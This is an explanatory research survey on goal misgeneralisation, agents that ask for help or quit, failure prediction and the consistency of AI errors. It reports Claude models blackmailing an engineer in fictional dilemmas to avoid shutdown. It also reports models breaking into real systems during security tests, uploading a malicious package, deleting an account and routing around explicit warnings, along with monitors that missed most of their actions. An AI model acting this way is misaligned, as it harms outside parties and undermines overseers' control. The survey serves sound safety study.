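In a simplified mathematical model where training changes only the weight on each policy, policies that earn less than the highest reward shrink toward zero weight. If two policies tie for the highest reward, the one that started with more weight extends its lead over the other for as long as worse policies remain. Training can therefore make a system that starts out uncertain between two goals more certain of one of them, without any evidence in that goal's favour.

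Retraining on recent data may not help either. In a version with tasks labelled by year, a model trained on 2025 tasks still underperformed on 2026 and 2027 tasks, and further training on 2026 tasks did not fix its performance on 2027 tasks. The researchers designed the models to fail this way, so the experiments show that such failures are possible but don't measure how often they arise naturally.

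### Alignment training that stays narrow

The best evidence from deployed models comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes seriously misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured its average rate of misbehavior across three such tests.

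| Extra training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with the model reasoning about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on dilemmas that resembled the tests improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The advice data looked less like the tests, but the model trained on it did best on the broader audit. The quality of the advice data mattered a great deal. The misbehaviour rate was 19% without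 a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values.

As in CoinRun, the model behaved well in one kind of situation and differently in others, while remaining competent. Kutasov and colleagues propose a somewhat different cause, gaps in the safety training. Almost all of that training consisted of ordinary chats. They think that when Claude 4 had to act on its own with software tools, it fell back on what its original training text suggested an AI would do in such a story. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. The CoinRun agent learned to run right because training rewarded it for doing so, whereas nobody has shown that Claude's safety training rewarded a rival goal. The study is therefore strong evidence of narrow generalisation but weaker evidence of goal misgeneralisation in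 the sense of Shah and colleagues.

Researchers still disagree about how to make alignment training generalise more broadly. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's values and on stories about well-behaved AIs, and the benefits survived later reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging early results. Documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations similar to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. In more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs. The two studies used different models, documents and tests, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

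The effects of training can also spread further than developers intend. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on something narrow, such as harmful advice in one field, becomes misaligned in many other fields. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) discusses this alongside goal misgeneralisation.

### The four questions for a wrongly learned goal

Held-out data from the training source will not reveal the failure, because a system pursuing either goal does equally well on it. Testers need situations where the two goals lead to different behavior, though they do not always have to guess the wrong goal first. In another game by Shah and colleagues, agents collected apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step rounds, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone.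 Running the test for 200 steps exposed this, and agents trained on 100-step rounds did not have the problem.

The model does not lose competence, by definition, and this lets it do more damage.

The system's confidence may fall, but evidence from CoinRun indicates that it falls too little or too late. The probability of the agent's preferred action carried some information, but more elaborate detectors did no better than requesting help at random. No comparable measurement exists for a naturally occurring case in a language model.

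It is unknown whether larger models fail in this way less often. A very weak agent cannot competently pursue the wrong goal, because it falls into the first gap whatever its goal is. Among the Claude 4 models, the larger Opus 4 was more likely than Sonnet 4 to misbehave in the fictional dilemmas. Opus 4.5 scored zero for misbehaviour on these tests after Anthropic changed its safety training.

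## Agents that ask for help, stop or hand over

In the video game CoinRun, timing an agent's calls to a mentor with the more elaborate uncertainty estimates worked no better than calling at random. An agent's estimate of its own uncertainty is useful only if it leads to a safer action at the right moment, so the threshold for acting on the estimate and the available fallbacks matter as much as the estimate.

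### From an estimate to an action

Before each action, the agent, or software that supervises it, estimates the chance that the action is a mistake. If the chance is above a threshold, the agent asks a person, stops the task or takes a safe default action, such as pulling a car over. The reply or a new observation changes the estimate, and the process repeats. Oh and colleagues suggest that programming agents could also return to the last saved version when uncertainty rises after a change.

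Chow's rule sets the threshold from the costs of a mistake and of an interruption. Suppose a user asks an agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, and the note contains two addresses. The balance is worth $10,000 and nobody can reverse the transfer. If the agent's chosen address has a probability p of being right, sending costs (1 − p) · $10,000 on average. Asking costs the user about $5 in time and delay. The agent should therefore send the money only if

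(1 − p) · 10,000 < 5, which means p > 99.95%.

The threshold falls if the user may not answer. In the table, a day's delay costs $100.

| Situation | Average cost of not sending at once | Send only if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| The user always answers | $5 | 99.95% |
| The user answers nine times in ten, otherwise the transfer waits a day | $15 | 99.85% |
| The agent cannot ask, so the transfer waits a day | $100 | 99% |

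A shirt in the wrong colour might cost only $10 to return. If asking a question still costs $5, the agent should order the shirt whenever it is more than 50% sure of the colour. So the same agent needs different confidence thresholds for different actions.

A 99.95% threshold is also hard to use. It allows one mistake in 2,000, so a developer would need many thousands of similar cases with known answers to check the agent's confidence at that level. Since language models are often overconfident, it is simpler to make the agent ask before every irreversible transfer, however confident it is.

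The more often agents ask for help, the more staff time they take up. If 1,000 agents each ask one question an hour and each answer takes three minutes, answering them is full-time work for 50 people. Plaut accepts that asking may become impractical when there are too many agents per supervisor. He argues that in high-stakes fields nobody should deploy agents that people cannot at least partly supervise. He also wants agents to act cautiously until help arrives, because people may respond too slowly.

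### Instructions to quit

The Bitcoin request comes from ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model simulates tools such as banking software, door locks and medical records. The requests are harmless but leave out something important, and the simulator creates situations where a careless agent is likely to do damage. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on these tasks. The model that simulated the tools also scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

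Every agent did the tasks under three sets of instructions. The standard set did not mention quitting. A "simple" set added that the agent could quit at any time. A "specified" set added that it must quit if it could not rule out harm or needed more information to act safely. The researchers had a colleague who knew nothing about the test write the specified instructions, so that they would not be tailored to the tasks.

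In the paper's Bitcoin example, the agent noted under both sets of instructions that the two addresses made the request ambiguous. With the simple instructions, it sent the money anyway, while with the specified instructions, it stopped and asked which address to use.

On average, the simple instructions raised safety by 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. The specified instructions raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The table shows the effect of the specified instructions on five of the models.

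| Model | Safety | Helpfulness | Tasks it quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 | 72% |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 | 12% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 | 0% |

The averages combine two groups of models with different results. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The six open-weight models gained only about 0.15 in safety and became slightly more helpful, but five of them quit fewer than one task in ten.

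Part of the safety gain is automatic, because an agent that quits before doing anything risky gets the full 3 points. If Claude 4 Sonnet had quit a random 72% of the tasks at the outset and handled the rest as before, its safety score would have been 0.72 × 3 + 0.28 × 1.01 ≈ 2.4, higher than its actual 2.22. Its helpfulness hardly fell, which is better evidence that it quit the right tasks. But a helpfulness score of 1 means only a small chance that the agent did what the user wanted, so the score had little room to fall. The scoring instructions also gave credit for explaining clearly what information was missing.

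GPT-5 quit 12% of the tasks. Quitting can add at most 3 points per task, so it could have raised GPT-5's average score by at most 0.35. The actual gain was 0.33. Either GPT-5 quit almost exactly the tasks it would have handled worst, or the instructions also made it more careful on the tasks it finished. Plaut, who supervised the study, acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of quitting from the effect of a reminder about safety. To separate them, he plans to add a comparison with instructions that stress safety without mentioning quitting.

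### Asking what the user meant

Quitting is wasteful if the user could easily supply the missing detail. An agent can't decide when to ask from a single confidence score, because the score may be low both for an ambiguous request and for a clear but difficult one. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore has the agent report two numbers at each step, its confidence in the next action and a score u for how incomplete the request seems. The score u ranges from 0, when the request has only one correct reading, to 1, when it lacks critical details. If u is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask. This applies the proposal by Kirchhof and colleagues to treat missing information from the user as a separate kind of uncertainty.

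Matsnev removed details from half of the tasks in two tests, online shopping and simulated household chores. An agent that asked about an incomplete request received the full version and continued. Matsnev scored the agents by F1, which is high only if most of an agent's questions are necessary and it asks about most of the incomplete requests. The table gives averages over five language models.

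| Method | F1, shopping | F1, household chores |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| One confidence score, which the agent can look back on | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate score for the request | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Asking about every task | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The last row follows from the design of the tests. An agent that always asks catches every incomplete request, and half of its questions are necessary. By this measure, the separate score did much better than a single confidence score. Compared with always asking, it was no better for household chores and worse for shopping, though it interrupted the user less. The agents correctly decided whether to ask in about 68% of the household tasks but only 49% of the shopping tasks, where a coin toss would have been right 50% of the time.

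No single threshold suited every model. On the household tasks, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 improved DeepSeek-V3.2's F1 from 0.72 to 0.88 but cut GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07, because GPT-5.1 then hardly ever asked.

The extra estimates may also have made the agents slightly less successful. Across all of Matsnev's tests, the success rate was 28.6% with one confidence score and 27.0% with the separate scores. He suggests that judging whether the request was complete used up reasoning the agents needed for the task, but the difference is small enough that it could be partly chance.

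Matsnev also found that confidence scores can seem more informative than they are. On the original household tasks, the geometric mean of GPT-5.1's confidence over all steps separated successful from failed runs with an AUROC of 0.91. Replacing the confidence scores with random numbers gave 0.92, because failed runs took more steps and the geometric mean of random numbers tends to be lower when there are more of them.

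### Predicting when a robot will fail

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that raises an alarm only when a robot's surroundings look unfamiliar and its plans are also unclear. To measure unfamiliarity, the method trains a small network to imitate another one on camera images and other readings from successful runs, then uses the small network's errors on new readings, much as Yu and colleagues did for unusual answers. To measure how unclear the plans are, it samples many possible sequences of movements and computes their entropy. Their variance would be misleading, because it is high when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, even though the robot may carry out either plan without trouble.

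Neither signal is reliable alone, since a robot may cope with an unfamiliar object, and its plans may be briefly unclear in a successful run. The researchers tested the alarm on five tasks, including folding a rope and pushing a chair. Setting it up required only 10 to 50 successful runs per task and no examples of failure. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures the alarm caught and the share of successful runs it did not flag, was 78%, compared with 67% for unfamiliarity alone and 74% for unclear plans alone.

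The researchers also tried an alarm that goes off when either signal is high. The table gives the results with the same type of threshold for both rules.

| Alarm goes off when | Failures caught | Successful runs left alone | Average time of a correct alarm, as a share of the time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals are high | 91% | 65% | 30% |
| Either signal is high | 100% | 5% | 2% |

Which rule is better depends on the costs. Let f be the share of runs that fail, m the extra loss when the alarm misses a failure, and d the cost of a needless stop. The either-signal rule catches another 9% of the failures but also stops another 60% of the successful runs, so it is better if

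0.09 · f · m > 0.60 · (1 − f) · d

If one run in ten fails, the rule is justified only when a missed failure is more than 60 times as bad as a needless stop. That ratio is plausible for a robot working next to people. But the rule would interrupt 95% of successful runs, so somebody would have to supervise the robot nearly all the time.

Römer and colleagues prove that, with some types of threshold, the chance of a false alarm in a successful run stays below a limit the developer chooses. The proof covers only familiar conditions, and it does not limit the number of missed failures. With those thresholds, the both-signals rule caught only 59% to 72% of failures. The rule would probably also miss a robot that skilfully pursues the wrong goal, because its plans would be clear.

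### What theory guarantees

Plaut illustrates the need for outside help with a problem called Heaven or Hell. An agent has to choose between two actions, one that earns a reward of 1 at every later step and one that earns 0 forever. Because the agent cannot undo its choice, it cannot learn the right action by trial and error, but a mentor who knows the right action can demonstrate it.

Plaut and his collaborators prove that an agent can learn from a mentor in this way and ask less and less often. Over T time steps, let the regret R(T) be the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's, and let Q(T) be the number of requests for help. Their algorithm guarantees that both grow more slowly than T:

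R(T)/T → 0 and Q(T)/T → 0 as T grows.

If Q(T) grew like the square root of T, for example, the agent would ask 100 times in 10,000 steps and 1,000 times in a million, so the share of steps with a request would fall from 1% to 0.1%. The limit on regret also restricts irreparable mistakes. An agent with a probability ε of choosing Hell at the start loses about ε · T on average, so its regret can grow more slowly than T only if ε shrinks towards zero as T grows.

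The algorithm asks for help when a situation is too unlike earlier ones. This requires a perfect measure of similarity, which Plaut calls unrealistic. For instance, if two clinics have identical patient records but different disease rates, no measure based on those records can tell them apart. The algorithm also requires that what the agent has learned carries over to similar situations.

The mentor must be available whenever the agent asks for help. The guarantee compares the agent with the mentor, so the agent can satisfy it while repeating the mentor's mistakes.

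The method also requires the agent to cooperate, and Plaut accepts that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He wants to use the method in training rather than to catch such agents after deployment. The aim is to produce an agent that remains uncertain about its objective and so has a reason to ask. This will not work if training makes the agent certain of the wrong goal, as happened with the small model that learned to answer as Alice.

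A theorem by Liaw and Plaut covers agents without a mentor. At each step, the agent either acts or abstains, and abstaining always earns 0. Acting earns a positive reward in fully familiar situations, and the reward changes only gradually as situations become less familiar. If the reward starts at 1 and can fall by at most 2 per unit of distance from a familiar situation, the lowest possible reward is 0 at a distance of 0.5 and −1 at a distance of 1. The agent can therefore explore close to what it knows, where mistakes lose little reward, and abstain far away, even if acting there would have earned more. Its average loss per step relative to the best possible policy again approaches zero. This agent too must measure distance correctly, and the situations must be independent draws from one distribution.

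### Claude models in real systems

In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models ran without the released versions' safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords.

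| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, and used a password leaked by one of the 15 machines that installed it | Simulated |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
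| An internal research model | Broke into neighbouring systems after its own target had shut down | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's machine after accidentally making its own target unreachable | Part of the exercise |

In its first report, on July 30, Anthropic explained that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. By that explanation, the models were simply too confident that nothing was real, and better uncertainty estimates might have prevented the harm. But Anthropic's fuller assessment in September concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that they had acted recklessly.

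Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet. When other copies of the model were shown each tool output on its own, they classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5's reasoning clearly identified the systems as real for only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers then replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to the malicious package, with and without added signs that the network was real. The signs raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it acted against outside systems in about 45% of replays either way. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, but in 22% of those replays the model then looked for a simulated way to do it.

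Better calibration would probably not have been enough to stop Mythos 5. In one replay, the researchers asked it for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to between 1% and 2%. If attacking a real company is 1,000 times as bad as abandoning an exercise, the model should stop at any probability above 0.1%, which is a tenth of its lowest estimate.

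Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text gave weak evidence that Mythos 5 was less certain it was in a simulation than its reasoning suggested. Their output indicated a real environment in 44 of the 234 actions where the reasoning referred to a simulation. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic considers the result inconclusive. Even if the descriptions were accurate, the replays suggest that a higher estimate of the chance that the environment was real would not have been enough to stop the model.

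Opus 4.7's error was about permission. In replays, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time, but it also answered that it was authorised to access the system 75% of the time. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, it answered every time that it had no permission. Adding a record that the business had existed for years barely changed how often the model acted against the company (69% before, 67% after). A banner that prohibited access lowered the rate to 23%, and a note from the operator lowered it to zero. A separate estimate of whether the attack was permitted might therefore have helped, but the model raised that question unprompted in only 1.5% of re-runs.

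The other two incidents show the value of letting an agent quit. The research model used about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. When the researchers changed the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty, it quit within four turns of losing its target in every replay. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit during the actual test, but another configuration error blocked the command. It tried seven more times during the run.

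A rule is also more effective when the model is reminded of it just before acting. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder to stay within the named systems came immediately before its next action, but in 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Anthropic believes that isolating the test environment from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. But some agents need internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately connected it to the internet.

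Newer models did better in a simulated version of the tests. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated at least part of the situation as fake. This time the situation was in fact simulated, so the results may not predict how these models would behave in real systems.

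Developers can also use a second system to decide when to stop the agent. Anthropic checked what its monitors would have done in three of the incidents. A classifier that reviews each action in Anthropic's programming product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's, perhaps because those actions looked like a normal exercise. A different monitor, which also reads the model's reasoning, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. It flagged about 50% when the researchers showed it the instructions, actions and results without the model's reasoning.

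## Which kinds of failure occur most often

How much confidence scores help in practice depends partly on which failures are common. In laboratory tests, errors on long tasks tend to vary between attempts, so repeating the task can reveal them. Records of deployed systems contain many ordinary software faults and mistakes that somebody happened to notice. Neither source is enough to reliably rank changed inputs, wrong targets and wrongly learned goals by frequency.

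### Systematic and inconsistent errors

When a model answers the same question many times, its errors are systematic if it makes the same mistake every time and inconsistent if the errors vary. Statisticians separate the two by splitting the average error into squared bias and variance.

Take a question with four options, A to D, of which A is correct. Write the correct answer as y = (1, 0, 0, 0), and write each answer f that the model gives in the same way, with a 1 for the option it chose. If f̄ is the average of its answers, then

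average of ‖f − y‖² = ‖f̄ − y‖² + average of ‖f − f̄‖²

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squared differences over the four options. The left side is the error, and the right side is the squared bias plus the variance.

If the correct answer is A, a model that always picks B has an error of 1 + 1 = 2, all of it bias. Asking it again doesn't reveal the error, because its answer never changes. A model that alternates between A and B has an error of 0 when it picks A and 2 when it picks B, so its average error is 1. Its average answer is (½, ½, 0, 0), so its squared bias is ¼ + ¼ = ½, and the remaining ½ is variance.

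| Answers over many attempts | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| A, B, C and D equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| A and B equally often | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The last model makes the fewest mistakes, but most of its error comes from variance. A high share of variance therefore means that repeated attempts would expose most of a model's errors, not that the model is often wrong. For the same reason, semantic entropy can detect inconsistent errors but not systematic ones.

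### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) used this split to ask whether very capable AI will fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Their main results use a logarithmic error, but squared error gave similar results.

The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open-weight Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were science questions (GPQA), general-knowledge questions (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench) and questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept changes to its training objective. Each model usually made at least 30 attempts at each question. For GPQA and MMLU, the worked examples in the prompt also varied, so the variance on those tasks includes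 sensitivity to the examples as well as chance.

The variance share rose with the length of the reasoning, or the number of actions, in every setting. Because models reason longer on harder questions, the researchers also divided the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. On GPQA, the longer half had a clearly higher variance share but about the same accuracy, and coding attempts with more actions showed the same pattern. Differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain this, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may also reason for longer when it is already going back and forth between answers.

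The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Doubling the group size halved the variance and left the bias unchanged. Agents often cannot use this remedy, because they cannot average actions such as payments after making them.

Model size had mixed effects. As the Qwen3 models got larger, variance's share of the error fell on easy MMLU questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though those results were noisy. The researchers also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As these networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, which means they learned to aim for the minimum sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

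Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In an accompanying blog post, they give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

The researchers make an exception for wrong training objectives. Better models may have almost no variance and depart very little from their training objective, but if that objective differs from what people want, the difference will remain and may come to dominate the error. The researchers believe their own tasks had little such error, but the tests could easily miss it. SWE-bench scores a program by its unit tests, so a program that exploits a flaw in the tests counts as free of error.

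### Objections to the accident conclusion

Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalysed the original data and argue that the measure itself could produce the apparent effect of model size. With the logarithmic error, a model that answers correctly eight times out of nine gets the maximum error-incoherence of 1, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the right answer once gets 0.125.

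Over a set of multiple-choice questions, error-incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's most common answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. The invented figures below show how this ratio changes when a model improves. Each model answers each of 100 questions ten times.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets wrong, with the same answer | 40 | 5 |
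| Questions it gets wrong in two attempts out of ten | 20 | 10 |
| Questions it always gets right | 40 | 85 |
| Answers that differ from its most common one | 40 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 440 | 70 |
| Error-incoherence | 9% | 29% |

The large model changes its answer half as often as the small one, but its error-incoherence is three times as high because most of the systematic errors are gone. Graham and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data when they compared the smallest and largest models of three open-weight families on the hardest fifth of MMLU. Error-incoherence was higher for the largest model in two of the families, but in all three, the largest model's answers contradicted each other less often and three other common measures of inconsistency were also lower.

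Both results can be useful. How often a model changes its answer indicates how predictably it behaves, but estimating what fraction of its errors repeated sampling could reveal requires something closer to the variance share. This objection is also weaker against the finding about long reasoning than against the finding about size, because models are less accurate on questions that need long reasoning, and lower accuracy alone would tend to push error-incoherence down.

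Other critics dispute the measure's relevance to dangerous behaviour. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of the model's error is variance, but according to the post this is not reassuring, because the model makes so few errors that it could be extremely capable. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that this would be a much better position to be in, because if the model pursued a goal that training had not given it, the goal would probably not stay the same across copies or over time. He made an exception for a model that developers had directly trained towards a harmful goal.

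The post also argues that bias need not come from a wrong goal. The smallest networks in the imitation experiment made consistent errors because they lacked ability, and a model that always gives the same wrong date for a battle is biased but has no hidden aim. This weakens the link between the two parts of the error, bias and variance, and the two kinds of danger. *The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes* similarly argues that variance comes from at least three mechanisms with different causes and remedies.

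Sohl-Dickstein accepted that parts of the blog post were sloppy and revised it to make clear that the measure concerns only the make-up of the errors. He still expects measured trends to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. His critics doubt that trends in small models will hold for such systems, and more data from current models would not resolve the disagreement.

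Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, objects to using the result in governance. Researchers can compute bias only on tasks with known answers, and organisations that deploy AI mostly use it on tasks where nobody knows the answers. Her main concern is what she calls epistemic drift, in which a model stays consistent and passes its standard checks while its outputs gradually become less accurate. In principle this would count as bias, but only if somebody kept collecting correct answers. Kinne has a commercial interest, since she founded a company with a method for detecting such drift. Her point about missing answers holds regardless, and the pneumonia classifiers and the first Epic sepsis model are examples.

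### Repeated runs of newer models

The models in the original experiments date from 2025. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of 165 general assistant tasks (GAIA) and 26 customer-service tasks (τ-bench). If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is

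(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores only 0.36.

Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This may partly be because they fail more often, since an agent that always fails gets a perfect consistency score. The agents handled tool timeouts and errors well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request. The study did not split errors into bias and variance, so it supports the earlier finding of inconsistency on long tasks but does not directly replicate it.

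A faulty answer key can distort such measurements. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task correctly on every attempt appears to have a systematic error. Removing the faulty tasks improved the agents' measured calibration, because some of their apparent overconfidence had come from correct work marked wrong.

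Vague instructions may also make results vary. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that clearer instructions made agents more reliable, but that agents could still behave inconsistently on well-specified tasks. One suggested reason is that an agent chooses different plans in different runs, and some plans are more fragile than others.

Current models are much more consistent on short questions. Graham and colleagues wrote 175 clear questions on which a model should not be indifferent, and put each one 20 times to 16 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Another model sorted the answers to each question into positions that one speaker could not sincerely hold together. On average, a model's answers to a question fell into 1.06 positions, where 1 means perfect consistency. This is compatible with the results on long tasks, because most of the models answered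 with their reasoning mode off and none had to carry out a series of actions.

The same test gave very different results for models that researchers had trained to misbehave. A model trained to write insecure code gave answers expressing about 2.4 positions per question, and when asked who it was, it gave five incompatible descriptions of itself. Such models may be poor stand-ins for a system that consistently pursues a wrong goal, so experiments on them may exaggerate how erratic that system would be.

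Inconsistent behaviour gives some warning of errors. In the 8,000 agent runs of *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), accuracy was 82% to 87% on tasks where the agent used at most two different sequences of actions, and 41% to 65% where it used four or more. Part of this gap comes from task difficulty, since among easy tasks it shrank to 16.5 percentage points for Gemini and about zero for Claude. On the tasks where agents behaved consistently, 13% to 18% of the results were still wrong, and a rule that flagged only inconsistent behaviour would have missed those errors.

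### Failed runs of multi-agent systems

Repeated runs show whether a failure is consistent, but to find its cause, someone has to read the record of what the system did. Cemri, Pan and colleagues did this in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) for systems in which several language-model agents divide up a task. With help from human experts, they used 150 records to draw up a list of 14 kinds of failure in three groups: flaws in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and poor checking of the finished work. They then assembled more than 1,600 labelled records from seven popular systems.

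The coders agreed closely, with a κ of 0.88. κ is 0 when coders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree on every case. For example, if two coders would agree on half of the cases by chance, a κ of 0.88 means they agreed on 94%.

Close agreement shows that people can apply the list of failure types consistently, but another list might divide the same failures differently. Cemri and colleagues group failures by where in the system something went wrong. An agent that ends a task too early may have lost track of the task, or training may have rewarded it for finishing quickly. Both cases could get the same label, although only the second involves a wrong training target.

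The proportions also depend on the task. *MASLab* (2025) examined one system, AgentVerse, that had stood out in its tests. Formatting errors, in which an agent did not produce its response in the required form, made up about a fifth of the system's failures on difficult science questions and 57% on mathematics problems. An ordinary program can catch these errors by checking the format, without estimating uncertainty.

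*MAESTRO* (2026) reports that multi-agent systems often finish a failed run without any error message. Several language models labelled the causes of failures from the same final responses and correct answers, and their labels sometimes differed. Language models can label thousands of failures automatically, but the count for each cause may depend on which model did the labelling.

### Outages at Google

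Companies also keep records of their own failures. In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) studied outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines, a chain of programs that continuously prepares data and trains models. They drew on almost 15 years of experience with such systems. For each outage, they asked whether it was specific to machine learning and whether it came from spreading the work over many computers. Most outages were not specific to machine learning.

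McGlohon (2021) reports in *Demystifying ML in Production* that about 30% of the failures were inherent to machine learning and 40% were inherent to distributed systems. The two percentages come from separate questions, so they need not add up to 100%. Typical causes included overloaded machines, poorly tested software updates, and unexpected interactions between systems.

If a fault stops the pipeline from delivering new models, the old one stays in use while the world changes, and its errors increase. This looks like a distribution shift, but the remedy is to repair the pipeline, not the model. Underwood (2021), in *SRE for ML*, says that once a model is stable, quality problems often come from stalled pipelines, a shortage of computing resources or wrong settings.

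Google's own engineers classified the outages, and they had access to technical details that outsiders rarely see. However, they could only classify events that somebody had recognised as outages, and a model that accurately predicts the wrong target may never cause one. The study is good evidence that ordinary engineering prevents many failures of machine learning systems, but it contains little information about wrong targets.

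The record of failures also predates today's language-model agents. Agents still have ordinary software faults, and they add risks that a prediction pipeline does not have, such as deleting files or spending money.

### Recalls and incident databases

Failures of medical devices are more publicly documented because regulators publish recalls. Kinne cites a 2025 study in *JAMA Health Forum* of nearly 1,000 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared for sale. Of the recalls, 43% took place within a year of authorisation. Devices that had not gone through clinical trials were recalled disproportionately often.

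The 43% is a share of recalls, not of devices. It may overstate how early problems arise, because many AI devices are recent, and a device on sale for only a year cannot yet have been recalled in its third year. The link with missing trials may be causal, since a trial might have revealed the defects before sale, but devices that skip trials may also differ from the others in other ways.

A recall also does not identify the kind of failure. A manufacturer may recall a device because its model misreads scans from a new type of scanner, because the software crashes, or because the label is wrong. Only the first would be distribution shift, so the 43% doesn't show how many recalls a better confidence score could have prevented.

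Public incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database, cover many more kinds of system. Contributors submit reports, mostly from the news, and editors sort them. These databases are useful for finding out what can go wrong. Raji and Dobbe, for example, used incidents with real systems to test the vocabulary of 2016. The databases are much less useful for estimating rates, because nobody knows how often people used the systems without an incident. A chatbot with a hundred million users will appear in the news more often than one with a thousand, even if it is safer per conversation.

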